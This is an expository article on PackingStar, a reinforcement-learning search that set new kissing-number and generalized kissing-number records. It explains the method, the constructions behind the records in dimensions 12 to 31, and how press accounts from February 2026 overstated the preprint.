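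The program calculates the remaining entries from g and the core, so the Filler does not choose them, and the rank stays at n. With four allowed cosines in 24 dimensions, there are still 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, ways to fill in the first 24 entries, although most of them do not give a vector of length 1.

### The hexagon as an example

In two dimensions, one can check every candidate by hand. Suppose that the starting table has two vectors with a cosine of 1/2, pointing at 0 and 60 degrees, and that the cosine set is −1, −1/2 and 1/2. A new vector has cosine a with the vector at 0 degrees and b with the one at 60 degrees. The core's table and its inverse are

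A = [1, 1/2; 1/2, 1] and A⁻¹ = 4/3 × [1, −1/2; −1/2, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The length condition then becomes 4/3 × (a² + b² − ab) = 1, or

a² + b² − ab = 3/4.

There are nine possible rows. This table shows the value of a² + b² − ab for each of them:

| | b = −1 | b = −1/2 | b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = −1** | 1 | **3/4** | 7/4 |
| **a = −1/2** | **3/4** | 1/4 | **3/4** |
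| **a = 1/2** | 7/4 | **3/4** | 1/4 |

Exactly four rows qualify: (−1/2, 1/2), (−1, −1/2), (−1/2, −1) and (1/2, −1/2). They are the vectors at 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, which complete the hexagon.

The other rows fail in one of two ways. If the value is below 3/4, the cosines describe a vector of length 1 that sticks out of the plane. For example, the vector for the row (1/2, 1/2) is at 60 degrees to both starting vectors, which requires at least three dimensions. If the value is above 3/4, no vector of length 1 has those cosines in any number of dimensions.

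Each pair of the four new vectors must also have an allowed cosine. Suppose the Filler adds the vector at 120 degrees and then tries the row (−1, −1/2). Multiplying this row by A⁻¹ gives (−1, 0), so the new vector is −1 times the first starting vector plus 0 times the second. Its cosine with the vector at 120 degrees is therefore −1 × (−1/2) = 1/2, which is allowed. The cosines of the other pairs are also allowed, so the table grows to six rows. It stops there because the only rows that pass the length condition now belong to vectors already in the arrangement. Adding one of them again would put a cosine of 1 off the diagonal, which is not allowed.

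### Learning which cores lead nowhere

The order of the choices makes no difference to the hexagon, but a poor start can end a game with fewer than six vectors. Suppose the cosine set also contains 0 and the first two vectors are perpendicular. The length condition is now a² + b² = 1, and the only new rows that satisfy it are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Adding them gives a square of four vectors, 90 degrees apart. A fifth vector would need a gap of at least 120 degrees between neighbours, so the game ends at four.

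The Filler learns to avoid such starts through another tree search, in which each branch is a sequence of rows. It records how often it has followed each branch and how large the final tables were, and it balances success against novelty with a formula much like the one in the simulation. There are usually too many possible rows to list, so the program draws a new one at random when the score for exploring is at least as high as the score of the best existing branch.

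Many different cores can still lead to the same kind of arrangement, and learning about each one separately would waste time. In the 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues describe a way to group them using algebra. The basic idea can be seen in two dimensions, where a core with cosine c has determinant 1 − c². Any two vectors of the hexagon that are not opposite each other can serve as a core. The determinant is always 3/4 for these cores and always 1 for those of the square.

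This difference rules out moving from one shape to the other. If all cosines are fractions, any two cores of the same arrangement have determinants whose ratio is the square of a fraction. The determinants of the hexagon and the square have a ratio of 3/4, which is not the square of a fraction, so no arrangement of this kind can contain both. PackingStar labels each core using the determinant and finer invariants from number theory, and the label stays the same however the Filler continues.

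For each label, the program records the number of games, the average final size and how much the sizes vary. If a label has led to small tables often enough and with little variation, the program abandons any new core with that label and uses the old average as its result. In the two-dimensional example, it could soon stop building on squares. In higher dimensions, this is sensible but not guaranteed to be right, because different arrangements can share a label, and one of them could be much larger than the average.

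### Removing rows

After the tree search has chosen the early rows, the Filler completes the table by picking valid rows at random until none are left. Each new vector rules out others, so even a good core can lead to a dead end. The program therefore makes several random completions and keeps the largest.

The Corrector then gives every vector outside the core a probability of staying in the arrangement, and each one is kept or removed at random according to that probability. The core always stays, since losing it could change the label or the dimension. To remove vectors, the program only has to delete their rows and columns from the Gram matrix, which always leaves a valid table. The Filler completes the smaller table again, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

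Other methods also tear down part of a solution and rebuild it. Operations researchers call this "ruin and recreate". Lin used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding assistant for records in dimensions 32 to 35 and 37 to 39, and it proposed and programmed a loop of this kind. Kallal and colleagues' simulated annealing also added and removed vectors. PackingStar differs in that it learns which vectors to remove, whereas annealing picks them at random.

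The Corrector's network takes as input each vector's n cosines with the core, which are enough to reconstruct the whole table. Twelve layers of attention then compare every vector with all the others, so the probability for one vector can depend on the rest of the arrangement. Swapping two rows of the input swaps their probabilities and changes nothing else, so the numbering of the spheres doesn't matter.

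### One reward and two ways of learning

Ma and colleagues describe the search as a cooperative game in which both players receive the same reward, the number of rows in the final table. This is game theory in a limited sense because the players have no conflicting interests, so one could equally describe the system as a single search with two kinds of move.

The detailed training procedure divides the reward slightly differently. The Filler's tree receives the final number of rows, while the Corrector receives the change in that number after each round of removing and refilling. If the Corrector removes 20 vectors and the Filler then adds 23, the change is 3; if the Filler adds only 18, it is −2. Over a whole game, these changes add up to the final size minus the size before the first correction, so both agents are still rewarded for a larger table.

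The Filler learns by updating the averages in its tree. The Corrector learns through proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. A second output of the network estimates how much more the table will grow. Training makes similar removals more likely if the table grows more than estimated after a removal, and less likely if it grows less. The method also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, which keeps training stable. Many copies of the program play games in parallel, while one server maintains the shared tree.

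The Corrector has an additional training goal based on what Ma and colleagues call the spectrum, which is a count of how often each cosine occurs in a vector's row. In the hexagon, every row has one −1, two entries of −1/2 and two of 1/2, so all six vectors have the same spectrum. Vectors with the same spectrum often play the same part in an arrangement, and the extra goal trains the network to represent them similarly. This gives the network some help in recognising symmetry, which it would otherwise have to learn from the reward alone.

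### Keeping the search inside the Leech lattice

For dimensions 25 to 31, PackingStar uses the optional constraint to confine the search to the Leech lattice. It needs this constraint as well as the cosine check because vectors in 24 dimensions can have suitable cosines without belonging to the lattice, and Leech lifting requires lattice vectors.

The program therefore rejects any row that does not correspond to one of the lattice's 196,560 shortest vectors. Each new row has at most that many candidates, compared with the 281 trillion ways of filling in the first 24 entries. As it was for Kallal and colleagues in 2016, the problem is now to pick as many vectors as possible from a fixed list so that every pair is compatible.

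This search allows only the cosines −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4, a narrower set than the construction requires. Leech lifting rules out cosines above 1/4 but permits −1/2, which is the cosine each Leech vector has with 4,600 others. PackingStar therefore cannot combine a vector with any of those 4,600. The restriction makes the search easier, but a larger set could exist outside the space the program explores.

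### Cutting up finished tables

When a game ends, the program cuts the finished table into pieces that can start new games. It first groups the vectors by their spectrum. It then repeats the count within each group, ignoring vectors outside it, and keeps splitting the groups until all the vectors in each group have the same counts. Each group's part of the table becomes a seed.

In one way of stacking balls in three dimensions, for example, six balls surround the central one in a flat ring, three sit in the hollows above, and three more sit below the ring, directly beneath those three. Each ball in the ring has another exactly opposite it, so its row contains a −1, while the rows of the upper and lower balls do not. The program would therefore separate the ring, the two-dimensional hexagon again, from the three-dimensional piece formed by the other six balls.

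A new game usually takes place in the seed's own dimension, but it can also use a different dimension or cosine set, so a block from one kissing problem can be the starting point for another. PackingStar found the larger sets of Leech vectors behind the new records in dimensions 25 to 31 by reusing blocks. A search seeded with a block from a set of 488 vectors reached 496.

### Running PackingStar without the Corrector

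In the 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues tested the Corrector's contribution by running PackingStar with and without it on nine ordinary and generalized kissing problems. They tracked the best number of spheres found during training over several independent runs. Without the Corrector, the system often improved quickly at first, then got stuck at lower numbers, while the full system kept finding larger arrangements. The gap was especially large for the ordinary kissing problem in dimensions 13 and 14, for K(18, 1/3) and for K(20, 1/4).

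This comparison is good evidence that removing and refilling helps, as expected in a search where early choices block later ones. It is weaker evidence that learning helps, because it does not include a version that removes vectors at random or by a simple rule, which might also have escaped the dead ends. The full system may also have done better because it used more computing. The curves count training episodes, and each episode of the full system includes several rounds of refilling. If the version without the Corrector completed its table only once per episode, it had fewer chances to find a large arrangement.

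The test also compares PackingStar only with a reduced version of itself, not with simulated annealing. The search for sets of Leech vectors would suit that comparison, since both methods have been applied to it.

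## The records reported by February 2026

When the institute announced PackingStar's results in February 2026, the paper was in its third version, a preprint from that month. This version gave new lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 25 to 31 and for generalized kissing numbers in dimensions 12, 14, 17, 20 and 21. It also gave an arrangement in dimension 13 that beat every known rational one but not the overall record. The first version, from November 2025, already had the bounds for dimensions 25 to 31, the arrangement in dimension 13 and a collection of more than 6,000 arrangements in dimension 14, but its abstract did not mention generalized kissing numbers.

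### Dimensions 25 to 31

All seven bounds use Leech lifting, which takes sets of Leech vectors with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4 and replaces each vector in them with two or three lifted copies. Kallal and colleagues' largest set had 488 vectors. PackingStar found one with 496, which gives a bound of 196,560 + 496 = 197,056 in dimension 25.

| Dimension | Record of 2016 | PackingStar | Gain | Gain in percent |
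|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.03 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.07 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.35 |

These improvements are small compared with the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds. In 2011, Cohn and colleagues estimated that this gap grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each dimension above 24, which makes the upper bound in dimension 31 roughly ten times the lower one.

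The gains come from larger sets, a better way of assembling them, and extra spheres that earlier versions of the construction left out.

### Larger sets

The 496 vectors have a clear structure, unlike the 488 of 2016. According to Ma and colleagues, they consist of 28 blocks of 16 vectors and one block of 48. Each block is a cross, made up of two opposite vectors along each of its perpendicular axes. The small blocks have eight axes and the large one has 24. PackingStar found many different sets of 496, and all of them have this block structure.

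Kallal and colleagues had suspected that the best set would have symmetries theirs lacked, and the result fits that guess. The 488-vector set that led PackingStar to 496 contains a block from the best arrangement for K(16, 1/4), which has 288 vectors. Cohn and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2011 as a set they could build by hand, before a computer search gave them 480.

Cohn and colleagues proved that no such set can have more than 850 vectors, so the construction can reach a total of at most 197,410 in dimension 25, about 0.2 percent above PackingStar's figure.

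### A better assembly

From dimension 26 on, the construction uses several sets, and the number of copies depends on a second, much smaller arrangement in the new dimensions. In dimension 29, the smaller arrangement is a kissing arrangement of 40 vectors in five dimensions. The searcher has to divide these vectors into equilateral triangles and opposite pairs and match each group with one set of Leech vectors. A triangle adds two spheres for every Leech vector in its set, and a pair adds one. Triangles make better use of the 40 vectors because they add twice as many spheres as pairs but use only three vectors instead of two.

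Cohn and colleagues divided the 40 vectors into eight triangles and eight pairs, so the construction gained 8 × 2 + 8 = 24 times the size of a set. PackingStar's version has twelve triangles and two pairs, which gives 12 × 2 + 2 = 26. The gain of 1,224 in dimension 29 therefore breaks down as follows:

- 24 × 8 = 192 from enlarging the sets from 488 to 496
- 2 × 496 = 992 from the better division
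- 40 from extra spheres in the five new dimensions

In dimension 31, the small arrangement has 126 vectors in seven dimensions. The old division into 24 triangles and 27 pairs counted for 75 sets, and PackingStar's division into 42 triangles counts for 84. The nine additional sets add 9 × 496 = 4,464 spheres. Larger sets add another 886. The step from 488 to 496 across 75 sets accounts for 75 × 8 = 600 of these, and replacing the 27 sets that fell short of 488 in 2016 accounts for the other 286. The rest of the gain is 126 extra spheres.

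| Dimension | Larger sets | Better division | Extra spheres | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 192 | 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |

Almost three quarters of all the spheres gained in these dimensions come from dividing 40 vectors and 126 vectors differently. Ma and colleagues credit PackingStar with both divisions. Finding them is a much smaller problem than choosing sets from 196,560 Leech vectors. For the 126 vectors, the task is to pick 42 triangles that do not overlap from only 672 equilateral triangles of the right kind.

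Neither division can be improved, because the net gain is the number of vectors minus the number of groups, and no group can have more than three members. That limits the gain to 26 for 40 vectors and 84 for 126 vectors. The older divisions already reached the same limit in dimensions 25, 26, 28 and 30.

Dimension 27 is the exception. Its small arrangement has twelve vectors in ordinary three-dimensional space, and PackingStar kept the 2011 division into two triangles and three pairs, which counts for 7. A division into four triangles also exists and would count for 8. Following each of the six edges of a regular tetrahedron in both directions gives twelve directions. These point to the twelve neighbours of a ball in the pyramid stacking, so they form a kissing arrangement. The three directions that run anticlockwise around a face, as seen from outside, are 120 degrees apart and form a triangle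 of the required kind. Each edge belongs to two faces and runs in opposite directions around them, so the four triangles use each of the twelve directions exactly once.

With four sets of 496, this division gives 196,560 + 8 × 496 = 200,528 spheres in dimension 27, which is 484 more than PackingStar's total, even without any extra spheres. Once the sets are found, the improvement requires no further computation. PackingStar therefore did not find the best result its construction allows, even in the construction's smallest and simplest part.

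### The extra spheres

After lifting, there is still room for vectors that lie entirely in the new dimensions. Such a vector is perpendicular to every Leech vector that was not lifted. Its cosine with a lifted vector is 1/√3 times its cosine with that vector's direction in the new dimensions, which is at most 1/2 when the two directions are at least 30 degrees apart. In dimension 26, the directions already in use form a hexagon, and a second hexagon turned by 30 degrees fits between them, adding six spheres. In dimensions 27 to 31, a second copy of the small arrangement fits in a similar way.

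Neither Cohn and colleagues nor Kallal and colleagues included these spheres. Their formulas end with the lifted vectors. Takhanov and Yun do include them in a general statement of Leech lifting, but credit that statement to the two older papers. The idea of adding these spheres may predate PackingStar. It did not depend on better sets, because the 30-degree condition does not involve the Leech vectors, so it would have added 126 spheres to the 2016 record in dimension 31.

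Dimension 25 got no extra spheres because its only two new directions, up and down, were already in use. But Cohn and colleagues had shown in 2011 that the lifted vectors there can sit at any height from 1/2 to 1/√3, about 0.577. At exactly 1/2, the north and south poles are 60 degrees from the nearest lifted vectors, so a sphere fits at each. Takhanov and Yun pointed this out in September 2026 and raised the bound to 197,058.

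Takhanov and Yun also improved on PackingStar in the other six dimensions. The flat vectors touch none of the others, so tilting all the lifted and extra vectors together by a small amount causes no overlap. They searched by computer over such rotations, including some applied to only part of the arrangement, and found room for two more spheres in each of dimensions 26, 27, 28 and 30, one more in dimension 29 and four more in dimension 31. They also independently checked all seven PackingStar arrangements by recomputing the cosines, and confirmed the sizes.

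### Spheres around two or three others

The February preprint's bounds for generalized kissing numbers are larger improvements in relative terms:

| n | α | Spheres in the middle | Previous bound | PackingStar | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 3 | 79 | 81 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 1/3 | 2 | 240 | 252 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 1/3 | 2 | 546 | 578 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 3 | 378 | 405 | 7.1 |
| 21 | 1/4 | 3 | 554 | 567 | 2.3 |

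Spheres that touch two others are in n + 1 dimensions, and those that touch three are in n + 2. The 81 vectors in 12 dimensions therefore describe 81 spheres in 14-dimensional space, each touching the same three mutually touching spheres.

PackingStar found at least 31 different arrangements of this size. The most symmetric is a product of two smaller ones. The first is a well-known set of 27 vectors in six dimensions, in which each vector has cosine 1/4 with 16 others and −1/2 with the remaining ten. The second is a set of three vectors in the plane that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and have pairwise cosine −1/2. Pairing each of the 27 vectors with each of the three, and multiplying every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, gives 27 × 3 = 81 vectors with 6 × 2 = 12 coordinates each.

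The cosine between two of these vectors is the product of the cosines between their parts. If only the triangle part differs, it is −1/2. If only the six-dimensional part differs, it is 1/4 or −1/2. If both differ, it is 1/4 × −1/2 = −1/8 or −1/2 × −1/2 = 1/4. No value exceeds 1/4, so the arrangement is valid. It has 311,040 symmetries, the product of the six-dimensional part's 51,840 and the triangle's six.

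PackingStar then repeated the 81-sphere arrangement and filled in the gaps to reach 405 vectors (5 × 81) in dimension 20, and built on that to reach 567 (7 × 81) in dimension 21. In both steps, the most symmetric version was the most useful starting point. All three arrangements use only the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4, and Ma and colleagues later proved that none can be larger using only those cosines.

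The most symmetric versions of the three new records also turned out to be slices of a known arrangement of 891 vectors in 22 dimensions, which comes from the Leech lattice. PackingStar found the records without being restricted to that arrangement, but they are still connected to the same lattice that underlies the results in dimensions 25 to 31.

The 578 vectors in dimension 17 consist of two copies of the 288-vector arrangement for K(16, 1/4), one in a layer at height 1/3 and the other in a layer at height −1/3, plus one vector at each pole. Vectors in the same layer have a cosine of at most 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3. To keep vectors in opposite layers within the same limit, the two copies must be turned so that together they form a valid kissing arrangement in 16 dimensions. PackingStar found four ways to do this.

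The 252 vectors in dimension 14 also have a simple description. Of these, 56 lie in the first seven dimensions. The other 196 come from seven crosses of 14 vectors each in the last seven dimensions. Each cross is paired with one coordinate axis of the first seven, and every vector in it appears twice, once tilted towards the positive end of that axis and once towards the negative end.

These results are better evidence for the method than the seven bounds above dimension 24, because PackingStar did not start from a nearly complete human construction and the arrangements have explanations that others can use. Ma and colleagues' 2026 revision adds two more generalized records, 704 in dimension 18 and 352 in dimension 22.

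### A rational arrangement in dimension 13

In dimension 13, PackingStar found several arrangements of 1,146 spheres, a record for rational arrangements, where the previous best was Leech and Sloane's 1,130. This doesn't change the lower bound for K(13), because Zinoviev and Ericson had reached 1,154 in 1999.

A rational arrangement is still useful because a computer can check all 656,085 pairs of spheres without rounding. It can also be a starting point for a larger arrangement, as the 1,130 spheres were for Zinoviev and Ericson. Shifting some of the 1,146 spheres might likewise make room for more, and nine more would set an outright record.

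Rational arrangements also tend to have a structure that people can understand. In the 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues explain one version of the 1,146-vector arrangement by splitting the 13 dimensions into six and seven. The best known kissing arrangement in six dimensions has 72 vectors, which fall into nine groups of eight, and the one in seven dimensions has 126, which fall into nine groups of 14. Any two vectors in the same group are perpendicular or opposite.

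The construction pairs each six-dimensional group with a seven-dimensional one. It joins every vector in the first group to every vector in the second and divides the result by √2 to give it length 1. This makes 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 vectors. The cosine between any two of them is at most 1/2, as required. If they differ in both halves, it is at most the average of 1/2 and 1/2, and if they differ in only one, it is at most the average of 1 and 0. There is also room for 54 vectors that lie entirely in the six dimensions and 84 that lie entirely in the seven, for a total of 1,146.

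The same recipe works in other dimensions. With two copies of the seven-dimensional arrangement, it gives 9 × 14 × 14 + 2 × 84 = 1,932 vectors in dimension 14, matching Ganzhinov's 2022 record. Other choices give 240 vectors in dimension 8, 840 in dimension 12 and 4,320 in dimension 16, sizes that mathematicians had first reached by other methods. People worked out the recipe from PackingStar's output, and it may be more useful than the number 1,146.

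### Arrangements without opposite pairs, and thousands of ties

Many of the best known arrangements are symmetric about the centre, so every sphere has another exactly opposite it. Some searches assume this symmetry. Kallal and colleagues added and removed Leech vectors only in opposite pairs to reduce computation.

One of PackingStar's arrangements of 1,146 spheres breaks this pattern. None of the 1,008 spheres in its main part has an opposite partner, so a search that added spheres only in opposite pairs could not have found them. Each one touches exactly 98 others in that part. The recipe above produces this part if the 72 six-dimensional vectors are divided differently, into eight groups of nine. Each group consists of three equilateral triangles in mutually perpendicular planes, and a triangle contains no opposite pairs. Joining these groups to eight of the nine seven-dimensional groups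 again gives 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 vectors.

In dimension 14, PackingStar produced more than 6,000 arrangements of the same size, none of which can be turned into another by rotating, reflecting or renumbering the spheres. No further vector with the allowed cosines can be added to any of them. None set a record. Such variety is not unusual in high dimensions. Takhanov and Yun have classified 1,579 different arrangements of 840 spheres in dimension 12. Their list is complete for one precisely defined family, whereas PackingStar's 6,000 are a sample whose size partly depends on how long the program ran.

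## The February 2026 announcement compared with the paper

The institute announced the results on 14 February 2026, according to *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, an article on the university jobs website AcademicJobs. The fullest Chinese account is Wang Chun's *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* ("With AI's help, Chinese team cracks classic mathematical problem"), a report for Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The news site Huanqiu carried it on 15 February. Peking University released a video on WeChat, and the South China Morning Post published "Romance between scientists and AI" on 19 February. Simon Wang's *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, a set of slides, quotes the video and gives the date and headline of the Post's report. Simon Wang made the slides with AI while writing a letter to the Post's editor.

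### The wording

Wang Chun opens by describing humans and AI exploring the unknown as companions, an "unprecedented romantic picture" in the history of science. Wang then writes that PackingStar confirms a new kind of collaboration, in which AI moves beyond auxiliary computation and begins to take part in the systematic exploration of high-dimensional structures. These sentences have no quotation marks or named speaker. Wang cites only one person by name, the institute's chair, Wu Libo, who spoke about the open platform and using engineering to offset the uncertainty of research.

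Neither "AI for Science 2.0" nor "true partner" appears in the report, the February preprint by Ma and colleagues, AcademicJobs' article, or the passages of the video that Simon Wang quotes. The closest term to "partner" in Wang Chun's text is the verb 结伴, to go somewhere in company. Simon Wang's letter argues that "each partner transforms the other", but that is a newspaper reader's interpretation. None of these accounts supports quoting the institute as having called PackingStar a true partner. The 2.0 slogan was coined for the NovaInspire platform, and its only connection to PackingStar is that the platform now includes PackingStar's key methods, according to Wang Chun.

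The talk of romance came from the Chinese team, who in the video called AI's help to young scientists "a kind of romance between humans and machines". The Chinese word, 浪漫, often refers to the poetry of a grand undertaking, but "romance" reads differently in an English headline about kissing numbers.

The accounts also differ on who deserves credit. Wang Chun names the institute first and Peking University and Fudan as joint developers, while AcademicJobs says that Peking University led. The preprint fits the AcademicJobs account better. Seven of its nine authors list a Peking University affiliation, five list the institute and two list Fudan, and some list more than one.

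### Thirteen dimensions

Wang Chun lists dimensions 12, 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 25 to 31 as places where PackingStar set new records for kissing numbers and generalized kissing numbers. Twelve of the thirteen are correct, but they are not all the same kind of record:

| Dimensions | What PackingStar improved | Ordinary kissing record |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 31 | The ordinary kissing number | Raised in all seven |
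| 12, 14, 17, 20, 21 | A generalized kissing number | Unchanged at 840, 1,932, 5,730, 19,448 and 29,768 |
| 13 | The largest rational arrangement | Unchanged at 1,154 |

The newspaper report does not explain what a generalized kissing number is, so a reader could easily think that the ordinary record had risen in dimension 17 or 20. Dimension 13 does not belong on the list, because the 1,146 spheres there are a record only among rational arrangements, as Ma and colleagues make clear in the preprint.

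One of Simon Wang's slides correctly describes the result as the first rational advance since 1971. The letter drops the word "rational" and calls it "the first advance in 13 dimensions since 1971", which overlooks the 1,154-sphere arrangement from 1999. AcademicJobs keeps the word but explains it as "integer cosines". The only integer cosines allowed between different spheres are 0 and −1, so an arrangement with integer cosines could have at most 26 spheres in 13 dimensions, two on each axis.

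Ma and colleagues also wrongly write in the preprint that PackingStar reproduced all known kissing configurations in dimensions up to 31. The largest they report in dimension 13 is 1,146, which is smaller than the largest known. The newspaper was right to leave out dimension 22. The preprint already lists a record there, 352 vectors with pairwise cosines of at most 1/5, but people made that improvement after studying PackingStar's structures.

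The records themselves are sound. Ma and colleagues state that others validated all of them and that the standard databases now include them. Takhanov and Yun later rechecked the seven arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31.

Wang Chun also calls continuous progress across so many dimensions extremely rare in the problem's three-hundred-year history. Such progress is uncommon, but PackingStar was the fourth work since 1982 to raise the record in every dimension from 25 to 31. Leech lifting links these dimensions, so their records tend to rise together. The five generalized records are more unusual, since no single construction like Leech lifting produces them all.

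### Seven advances in fifty years

The figure of seven appears in Wang Chun's report and, as "about 7", in Simon Wang's slides. It is a fair count of the publications that raised ordinary kissing records up to dimension 31. It may come from the preprint's references, which include seven such works, dated 1971, 1999, 2011, 2017 (the journal version of Kallal and colleagues' paper), 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 1971 work is slightly too old for a fifty-year window, but the laminated lattices of 1982 can replace it, so the total is still seven.

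The accounts are less accurate about the seven advances. Wang Chun writes that the earlier methods were hard to transfer and reuse, and according to Simon Wang's slides each advance used a completely different mathematical method. But Kallal and colleagues reused the 2011 construction with improved sets, and PackingStar later did the same. Ganzhinov extended his arrangement in dimension 10 to dimension 11, and Cohn and Li applied the same change of signs in five different dimensions. Mathematicians in this field routinely reuse one another's methods, and PackingStar's best-known records depend on such reuse.

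### The first systematic breakthrough by AI

Wang Chun calls the work AI's first systematic breakthrough in high-dimensional combinatorial geometry and coding theory. Ma and colleagues use nearly the same wording in a supplement to the preprint, calling it the "first genuinely systematic breakthrough". The newspaper repeated the paper's claim without inflating it or getting an outside opinion on it.

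The claim holds for kissing numbers if "systematic" means that one learning system set records in many dimensions. AlphaEvolve had improved only dimension 11, and the 2016 simulated annealing method, which improved seven dimensions at once, does not learn from experience. The claim is harder to judge for the wider fields, because Ma and colleagues compare PackingStar only with AlphaEvolve and do not survey other uses of AI in geometry or coding theory. The term "coding theory" is accurate in that mathematicians call any set of well-separated points on a sphere a spherical code, but the preprint does not present a new error-correcting code of the kind that phones and disk drives use.

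In the same month, another AI system worked systematically on a neighbouring problem. Math Inc's *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) describes how its system Gauss took the published proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions and, within two weeks, rewrote it in a form that a computer can check step by step. This expanded the whole project, which also covers dimension 8, from about 70,000 lines to about 200,000. Gauss confirmed a theorem that people had already proved, while PackingStar found new arrangements, and the first PackingStar paper is three months older. The comparison therefore doesn't undermine PackingStar's priority, but the claim to be "first" depends on whether a breakthrough means finding new objects or checking proofs.

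Sphere packing, the problem of how densely spheres can fill space, is easy to confuse with the kissing problem, which concerns only how many spheres can touch one sphere. Wang Chun includes Maryna Viazovska's 2022 Fields Medal, which she received for work on packing, in the history of the kissing number. Ma and colleagues similarly cite the packing proofs of 2017 in support of the exact kissing numbers in dimensions 8 and 24, although mathematicians had established those numbers in 1979.

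### "Optimize" and "create"

The newspaper describes AlphaEvolve's result as optimising a single point with a method that is difficult to generalise. In the preprint's supplement, Ma and colleagues argue that AlphaEvolve adjusts explicit coordinates, which makes it numerically unstable and exponentially harder to use as the dimension grows, and that more computing power cannot overcome this. PackingStar works with cosines and reuses parts of earlier solutions, which in their view is why it "scales to higher dimensions while AlphaEvolve cannot". They conclude that AlphaEvolve shows AI can "optimize" geometry, while PackingStar shows it can truly "create" it.

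The technical argument is partly right, because a table with only a few allowed cosines does narrow the search. But coordinates can also be exact. Many of the vectors in Cohn and Li's constructions consist only of 0, 1 and −1, which a computer can multiply without rounding. The table of cosines also saves little space. AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres take 11 coordinates each, or 6,523 numbers, and PackingStar would need just as many, because each sphere requires 11 cosines with the core vectors. The number of possible rows still grows exponentially, since with four allowed cosines each additional dimension multiplies it by four. In dimensions 25 to 31, PackingStar's search is manageable because people restricted it to the 196,560 Leech vectors.

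AlphaEvolve could in principle have used the same restriction, because it writes programs, and a program can fill in a Gram matrix or select Leech vectors. Ma and colleagues did not run the two systems on the same problem, so "cannot" was an untested prediction about AlphaEvolve. The preprint reports no improvement by PackingStar in dimension 11, the one case where AlphaEvolve held a record.

They also argue that AlphaEvolve's success would be hard to repeat elsewhere because the 592 spheres it supposedly started from were loose enough to move. They first say that AlphaEvolve "likely" adjusted the known arrangement, then state as fact in the next sentence that it "relies on" that arrangement. But moving spheres has also worked in other dimensions, as with the 1999 record in dimension 13 and Takhanov and Yun's later additions to PackingStar's arrangements.

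The distinction between optimising and creating is more useful when applied to individual results. PackingStar's arrangement of 81 vectors in dimension 12 had no known predecessor of that size, and mathematicians could explain it and build on it, so "create" is a reasonable word. In dimension 25, the program enlarged one ingredient of a 2011 construction by eight vectors, which is optimisation, even though the new set has a much clearer structure than the old one. The distinction fails as an account of how the systems work, since PackingStar itself optimises a reward, which is simply the number of rows in its table.

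The preprint's conclusion goes further and describes PackingStar as "[t]rained from scratch without any human-designed priors", meaning without built-in human knowledge. This can't be true of dimensions 25 to 31, where Ma and colleagues specify the Leech lattice as a constraint. Their overview of the method says instead that a game can start either from scratch or from known geometry. AcademicJobs reported both that the system "ran from scratch" and that a game can start from slices of the Leech lattice.

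### Symmetry

Another claim changed between the paper and the press. Ma and colleagues write that some of their arrangements challenge "long-held antipodal paradigms", the habit of placing spheres in opposite pairs. Wang Chun described this as a break with traditional symmetrical constructions and a discovery of "asymmetric" configurations. Simon Wang claimed on one of his slides that AI had shown mathematicians they were wrong about a decades-old assumption.

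An arrangement without opposite pairs can still be very symmetric. An equilateral triangle is one example, and the best version of the 81 vectors in dimension 12 is another. Ma and colleagues themselves call such structures "asymmetric", which encourages the confusion.

Mathematicians also knew that opposite pairs are not necessary, since one ordinary way of stacking balls in three dimensions gives each ball the maximum of twelve neighbours without arranging them all in opposite pairs. Kallal and colleagues used opposite pairs for practical reasons, not because they believed the best arrangement must have them. The interesting but narrower discovery is that the main block of the 1,146 spheres in dimension 13 can consist entirely of opposite pairs or contain none.

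### Communications and coding

Wang Chun connects the kissing number problem to satellite communications, quantum coding and data compression, and says NovaInspire could use PackingStar's methods in new materials and drug discovery. Coverage of earlier work made similar connections. The release about Ganzhinov that HIIT republished mentioned mobile communications and satellite navigation, but as uses of "similar problems". Popular Science called the advance largely conceptual but predicted benefits for telecommunications.

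Kissing arrangements are linked to communication. A transmitter can represent a message by n numbers, the coordinates of a point. Noise shifts the point, and the receiver chooses the nearest point on an agreed list. Signals whose points are the same distance from the centre use the same energy, and noise is less likely to turn one into another if the points are far apart. A kissing arrangement is therefore a list of equally strong signals at least 60 degrees apart.

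The new records would hardly improve such a list. Choosing among N signals conveys log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of signals adds only one bit. PackingStar's largest gain, in dimension 31, raises the number of signals from 232,874 to 238,350 and the information per signal from about 17.83 to 17.86 bits. The gain in dimension 25 is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A practical system also needs a fast way to find the nearest signal, and might do better with fewer signals that are easier to decode. Ma and colleagues suggest that rational arrangements make encoding and decoding more efficient. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

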